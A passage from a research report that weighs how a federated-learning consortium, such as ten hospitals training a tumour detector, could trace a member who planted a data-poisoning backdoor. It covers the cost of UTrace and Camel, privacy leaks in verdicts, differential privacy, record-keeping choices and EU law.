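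Both methods probably did better in these tests than they would in practice, because the owners' data had nearly the same mix of labels, whereas real hospitals have different patients and scanners. A threshold set on similar owners may flag an unusual but innocent hospital. UTrace also measures influence, not intent. If one hospital's screening unit innocently stamps squares on its scans and thereby causes the backdoor, the hospital will rightly score high, and someone will have to look at the scans to find out why.

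### What an investigation costs

The time required depends on how far the servers trust one another. In the semi-honest setting, every server follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can. In the malicious setting, a server may also break the protocol. Rose and colleagues measured or estimated the following times for CIFAR-10.

| | UTrace | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, semi-honest, local network | 374 hours | 696 hours |
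| Preparation, malicious, local network | 1,372 hours | 2,734 hours |
| One trace, semi-honest, local network | 44–48 seconds | – |
| One trace, malicious, local network | 187–217 seconds | 27 seconds |
| One trace, malicious, slow network | 370–374 minutes | 73 minutes |

Preparation takes more than two weeks for UTrace even in the easier setting, and almost four months for Camel in the harder one. Camel prepares one altered model per hospital and then only has to run the suspicious input through each. UTrace needs less preparation but has to process the input at 50 checkpoints. The slow network, with a delay of 80 milliseconds per round trip, is more realistic for servers in different cities, but even six hours is short compared with most investigations.

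If the consortium saves UTrace's sketches during training, it has to do the preparation even if nobody ever finds a backdoor. It could instead save only the checkpoints and compute the gradients after an incident. The hospitals would then have to supply their data again, and the servers would need commitments to check it against.

### What a verdict reveals

Multi-party computation hides everything except the output, so the choice of output determines how much privacy the hospitals give up. With ten hospitals, a verdict that names one hospital or "nobody" has 11 possible values, while a full ranking has about 3.6 million. A list of scores with three decimal places has far more, and it also shows how close the hospitals' scores are.

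Someone filing a malicious complaint can use these differences to probe a hospital's data. Suppose they want to know whether hospital 7 trained on a particular patient's scan, and they submit that scan as the suspicious input with the label it had in training. If the scan is in the data, its gradient matches itself exactly, so it gets the highest possible record score. With k = 32 and learning rates scaled to sum to 1, replacing a record score of 0.5 with 1 raises the hospital's score by about 0.016. A precise list of scores could reveal this change, especially to someone who can compare it with the scores for a very similar scan. A ranking would change only if another hospital's score were within 0.016 of hospital 7's, and a result naming only the top hospital would change only if those two hospitals were competing for first place.

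An attacker could learn more by filing repeated complaints, altering a scan slightly each time until the verdict changes from one hospital to another. This would reveal inputs on which the two hospitals have almost equal scores, even if each verdict contains only a name.

UTrace assumes the people who complain are honest. Arc's receipts offer some protection, because a client can audit only a prediction the model really made. But an attacker can submit the patient's scan in the ordinary way, get a genuine prediction and request an audit of it. The consortium could require a radiologist to confirm that the prediction is wrong. This would block many such requests, since a model usually labels its own training scans correctly. It would also make it harder to frame a hospital by inventing an error, but not by using a real one that the hospital's unusual patients happened to cause.

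### Adding noise to the verdict

Differential privacy could limit these leaks, but a guarantee that covers whole hospitals defeats the purpose of the investigation, because its limits on statistical tests apply to a verdict as they do to a released model. At ε = 1 and a 1% false accusation rate, the investigation could identify a guilty hospital at most 2.7% of the time, however accurate the traceback was before noise was added. Finding 95% of culprits at a false accusation rate of 0.1%, as UTrace roughly does for BadNets, requires an ε of at least 6.9.

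Protecting individual records requires much less noise. With the same scaling, record scores lie between −1 and 1, so changing one record can change its hospital's score by at most 2/k, or 0.0625 for k = 32. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise needed to hide that change has a standard deviation of about 0.09. In the earlier example, hospital 7 scored 0.8 and the others 0.1, so it would still stand out. The servers could add the noise inside the joint computation so that nobody would see the exact scores. The noise protects the full list of scores, so publishing the list would use no more of the privacy budget than publishing the hospital's name alone.

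Each complaint adds to the privacy loss, though. If the hospitals wanted to keep the total at ε = 1 over ten complaints, they could allot 0.1 to each. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 0.88, larger than the gap between the guilty hospital and the innocent ones. They would do better to reserve the privacy budget for a few complaints that a radiologist has confirmed.

As with any private release of influence scores, this calculation holds only if the saved checkpoints come from differentially private training.

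### Models trained with differential privacy

The UTrace and Arc papers don't show that traceback works on checkpoints trained with differential privacy. Rose and colleagues list the training settings for their four datasets, and none includes differential privacy. Lycklama and colleagues mention releasing a differentially private model as a use for Arc, but they don't audit one in their main evaluation. They timed audits of robustness, fairness, the influence of individual records and the reasons for a prediction, but not the audit that uses Camel's unlearning to attribute a prediction to a data owner.

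Some evidence would probably survive the noise. The servers would add it to the model's updates, not to the sketches, so UTrace could still use the exact gradient of every record. Fu and colleagues found that private training replaced about half of the records ranked as most influential but only slightly impaired the search for mislabelled ones. A score that averages 32 records may well tolerate such changes.

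But the exact gradients are measured on models trained with noise. UTrace relies on some of its checkpoints having learned the backdoor, and it chooses them at regular intervals without knowing the attack in advance. If clipping and noise delay the backdoor until late in training, most of the checkpoints will come before it, and their sketches may show little connection between the stamped scans and the mistake.

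## What a consortium can choose, and what each choice leaves provable

Every method of finding a poisoner depends on what the consortium prepares before training. If nobody saved the updates or committed to the data, no later investigation can recover that evidence. The hospitals also need to agree on the rules before anyone is under suspicion, because after an attack the guilty hospital would have a say in how the others investigate it.

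### Decisions to make before training

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026) describes a design for organisations that want to train a model together without pooling their data. Kale, who works at Cisco, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, which has not adopted it. The design requires the organisers to specify the unit of protection, the privacy budget, the clipping rule, the minimum number of participants in a round, and how long they will keep updates, logs and checkpoints. Each member must be able to inspect these settings and must refuse to take part if any are missing.

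The unit of protection matters as much as ε. NIST (2023) defined a guarantee by ε and the unit together in its draft guidelines on differential privacy. It described an ε of 1 or less as conservative and noted that many real systems use values up to 20, which don't always give meaningful privacy. It also warned that a guarantee depends on ordinary security and access control. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*.

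Kale favours protecting a whole user or organisation when each can contribute many records. Liu and colleagues argued for protecting individual records in small federations. They seem to be right for ten hospitals, because the noise needed to hide a whole hospital would ruin the model.

The hospitals must then decide who may see individual updates. Kale points out that hiding updates conflicts with inspecting them for poison. A consortium can hide them from everyone and check only the sum and the finished model, or it can let a trusted party inspect them. It can also use cryptographic proofs or an enclave. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read, and it can prove what program it is running. Kale wants the organisers to record their choice and say how much risk of poisoning remains.

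A consortium can keep a basic log whatever else it chooses. Kale recommends recording events and identifiers but not raw data or readable updates. The log shows who took part in each round, which can help identify a culprit if attendance varies. But Kale also recommends pseudonyms for members where possible, which are useless to an investigator unless somebody keeps the list of real names.

Deciding how long to keep the updates is harder. Kale advises keeping the minimum that security, accountability and policy require. If discovery takes over a year, as Abtahi and colleagues estimate for their pathology example, a consortium that deletes updates after six months may have none left from the attack. The hospitals could keep the updates for as long as the model is in use, and perhaps a year longer. Each hospital should also sign its updates, or the operator could alter the archive to frame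 a member.

Someone must also have the power to open the archive. Giving that power to one party risks abuse, but requiring everyone's consent gives the culprit a veto. The hospitals could encrypt the archive and split the key so that any seven of the ten can rebuild it. A guilty hospital would then need three allies to block an investigation.

Finally, the hospitals must decide what the verdict may reveal. Releasing only a name reveals the least about patients, but the accused hospital can't defend itself without seeing the evidence. The consortium could announce the name to its members, show the accused hospital its own scores and let an independent expert review the rest of the evidence.

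### Five arrangements compared

The table shows what five combinations of these decisions leave provable after the hospitals have found the backdoor. It assumes that the cryptography works.

| Arrangement | What others can prove about a culprit | What an innocent member can prove | Privacy given up, and to whom | Poisoning still limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open updates, all saved | Its updates pushed the model towards the error | Its own signed updates did not | The operator, or a thief, can examine every update | No formal limit, but the operator can clip or reject updates |
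| Record-level privacy, with updates visible to a trusted operator or enclave | The same, if the operator or enclave saves exact updates | The same, if others trust the operator or enclave | The operator or enclave sees every update; outsiders learn little about any one record | Attacks with a few records, if members train as instructed |
| Secure sums over small groups | It fits the pattern of contaminated groups, with a real risk of error | It belonged to a group that tested clean | The server sees sums over, for example, six members | None, unless members prove the length of their updates |
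| Full secure sums with commitments and later investigation | Its committed data or updates explain the error, or it refused to open its commitment | What it committed to during training | Recipients of the verdict learn its contents; colluding servers may learn more | Oversized updates, if members prove their length |
| Full secure sums with organisation-level privacy, nothing kept | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nobody sees an update, and the model reveals little about any member | Attacks by a few members, if the protocol enforces clipping |

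With record-level privacy, a trusted operator can save as much evidence as an open archive contains, but only if the operator adds the noise itself, after averaging. Record-level privacy also limits the effect of poisoning, but that limit gives little protection against hundreds of stamped scans.

Committing to a dataset doesn't prove that a hospital trained on it. Hospital 7 could commit to clean scans and send an update computed from stamped ones. The servers can prevent this by training on the committed data themselves, as in Arc. Alternatively, the hospitals can commit to every update they send. A hospital that keeps copies of its updates can later open those commitments and prove exactly what it sent, so that investigators can compute its influence score. The agreement should therefore require members to keep copies.

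NIST (2025), in its guidance on attacks against machine learning, calls a choice Pareto inefficient if another choice would do much better on one goal without doing worse on another. Having the operator see every update and delete it after each round comes close to this. The hospitals have already exposed their updates to the operator, yet they have no evidence if a backdoor turns up later. Deletion protects the updates from a future break-in, but keeping them in an encrypted archive and splitting the key would remove much of that risk.

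### Why hospitals and phones need different arrangements

The most practical choice for the ten hospitals is probably patient-level privacy for the released model, with an enclave that combines the updates and stores them in an encrypted archive. For a model with a million four-byte parameters, each update takes up 4 MB, so ten updates in each of 1,000 rounds would fill only 40 GB. If a radiologist later found a backdoor and seven hospitals agreed to investigate, the enclave could compute influence scores from the exact updates. The members could then talk to the accused hospital's staff and check its logs.

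Security then depends on the enclave, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. Hospitals that don't trust it could commit to their data and investigate under encryption, but this would take weeks of computation even for a small image model. Secure sums over groups of six would take much less. However, group tests like FedGT's make too many mistakes to support an accusation, so the hospitals should use the results only to decide whose scans to inspect first.

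Almost the opposite choice suits a keyboard model trained on a million phones. With thousands of phones in each round, the model can tolerate enough noise to protect everything one phone contributes, and the same guarantee limits attacks by a few phones.

Full secure aggregation with device-level differential privacy and no saved updates makes sense for the phone keyboard. An archive of the phones' updates would fill 40 TB and contain traces of millions of private messages. It would also be of little use, because even a very accurate test would flag many innocent owners, and the keyboard's maker can repair the model without naming anyone.

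This leaves the keyboard vulnerable to anyone who controls thousands of phones, because the privacy guarantee puts almost no limit on what that many phones can do to the model. Kale requires the coordinator to check that participants are genuine, and recommends testing every model before release. The maker can also save the shared model after each round. This reveals nothing extra under the usual privacy accounting, and 1,000 models at 4 MB each take up only 4 GB. If somebody finds a backdoor, the maker can see when it appeared and return to an earlier version.

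### What existing programmes chose

Google's differential privacy guarantee for its Spanish Gboard keyboard model covers a whole device. Google also designed its training servers to hold phones' updates only in memory until combining them, so nobody can later examine what one phone sent.

Google has also developed confidential federated computation, in which phones encrypt their data so that only enclaves running approved programs can read it. It has used this system to find popular words missing from Gboard's dictionary. Each phone uploads its data with rules on which programs may use it, so investigators could read the data only if those rules already allowed for an investigation.

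Organisations have made different choices. In the MELLODDY project, ten pharmaceutical companies trained shared models to predict the properties of potential drugs. They used secure aggregation for the shared part of the model, and each company kept its own final layers private. This protected commercial secrets but left the server with no individual updates to investigate. In a study of brain tumour scans, 71 sites sent their updates to a central server that averaged them, so the operator could have saved each one. The payments network Swift tested a shared fraud detector with 13 banks in 2025, but used artificial transactions, so the banks didn't have to decide what to keep about real customers.

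More programmes may soon publish their settings. NIST (2026) planned to complete its public database of differential privacy deployments during 2026. To judge whether a programme could trace a poisoner, outsiders would also need to know who could see the updates and how long anyone kept them.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. Updates may count as personal data if they reveal something about identifiable patients. The hospitals would then have to justify archiving them, for example as a security measure, and delete the archive when that purpose ends.

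The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires records for high-risk systems. Such a system must log events automatically while it is in use, and its provider must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, says otherwise. The provider must also keep technical documentation, including a description of where the training data came from, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

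None of these duties explicitly requires anyone to save each hospital's updates. The logs cover the system's operation, so they could help the hospitals find the patients the backdoor affected, but not the person who planted it. Commitments could help document where the training data came from without anyone having to store the scans for ten years.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, with different dates for different uses:

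| System | Date on which the duties begin |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The tumour detector would normally count as a medical device. A bank's credit-scoring model falls under the 2027 date, but the Act excludes fraud detection from that category. A keyboard's word predictor would not normally be high-risk. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter to public hospitals. The National Law Review warns organisations not to mistake the delay for a general pause in regulation.

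The same amendment lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents it needs to check compliance. Such an order can't recover updates that nobody saved.

### Whether privacy or records should come first

Those who put contributors' privacy first have a strong case against archives. Kale recommends secure aggregation whenever several organisations train together, because a server that can read individual updates can leak them. An archive adds to this risk for as long as it exists, and hospitals may refuse to join a consortium that keeps one. Kale also advises against publishing per-round measurements that would let someone compare small groups, but investigators would use those same measurements to identify a culprit from attendance.

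Poisoning also appears to be rare. NIST says it is hard to carry out in the real world because an attacker needs some control over training. Its examples are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material the public could send them. But consortium members already have the access that most attackers lack, and known cases may be few partly because few people have looked.

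One reason to keep records is that other defences are weak. According to NIST, motivated attackers can get past methods that try to exclude malicious updates during training, while clipping and differential privacy help only partly and usually make the model less accurate. NIST presents tracing an attack to its source in the training data as an additional defence for when the others have failed.

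Privacy can also weaken the defences that operate during training. Palanciyan (2025), in *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, simulated networks in which contributors exchange updates without a central server. Stronger privacy often led to more false alarms and more missed attackers. Palanciyan concludes that careful tuning can strike a practical balance, although no setting maximises both privacy and robustness. The experiments tested detectors that look for unusual updates, so the results are less relevant to an investigation that starts from a known backdoor.

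Whether to seal records of updates or delete them depends partly on whose privacy is at stake. In a medical consortium, patients could be harmed by a leaked archive as well as by a poisoned tumour detector. But hiding which hospital sent an update mainly protects the hospital, and patient-level privacy already limits what the released model reveals about patients, so the case for sealed records seems stronger. With a phone keyboard, the contributor is also the person in the data, and identifying the phone that sent an update achieves little, so the case for deletion is stronger.

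### When nobody can be named

Even a well-prepared investigation can fail, so the consortium also needs a plan for poisoning it cannot trace. It can limit the damage in advance by testing each model before release, clipping updates and having a radiologist check the scans that the model classifies as healthy.

Another defence, which NIST lists among those with mathematical guarantees, divides the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each. The hospitals could train one model each and let the ten models vote on every scan. If eight vote "tumour" and two vote "healthy", two of the eight could switch their votes and the result would still be "tumour", by six to four. When a stamped scan appears, hospital 7's model would probably be the only one to call it healthy, which would show where the backdoor came from. But each model would learn from only a tenth of the data, and whoever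 runs the vote would have access to every hospital's model, so much of the benefit of joint training would disappear.

The members can also agree in advance to share the loss. If a backdoor costs the consortium €10 million and its ten hospitals split that equally, patients can receive compensation before anyone identifies the culprit. But the guilty hospital then pays only €1 million, and the nine innocent ones pay the rest. This is a weak deterrent to poisoning, and it may discourage careful hospitals from joining. The consortium could charge more to members that fail to keep the required records. This would give every member a reason to preserve evidence, and the consortium could apply the charge without proving who planted the backdoor.

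The remaining option is to repair the model. NIST lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to do this after a backdoor is detected. It also notes that most backdoors from malicious updates tend to fade once the attackers no longer take part regularly, although an attacker can make one last longer by placing it in rarely used parameters. A keyboard's maker could continue training with new phones and test whether the backdoor fades. The hospitals can't count on this, because the guilty member would still be taking part.

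The consortium could instead retrain without the suspects. If group tests narrow the search to two hospitals, it can exclude both without accusing either. It would keep eight members but lose at least one innocent hospital's data, unless the two had colluded. A hospital willing to be excluded itself could also exploit this rule to harm a rival by poisoning only the groups or rounds they share.

Kale describes removing one member's influence completely by going back to a checkpoint from before its first contribution and retraining from there. Removing a phone that joined late may require only a short rerun, but removing a hospital that took part from the first round would mean starting again. Retraining on the remaining members' data also uses more of the privacy budget. If each run has an ε of 1, the simplest calculation gives a total of 2. The consortium should therefore set aside part of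 its privacy budget for retraining before training begins.
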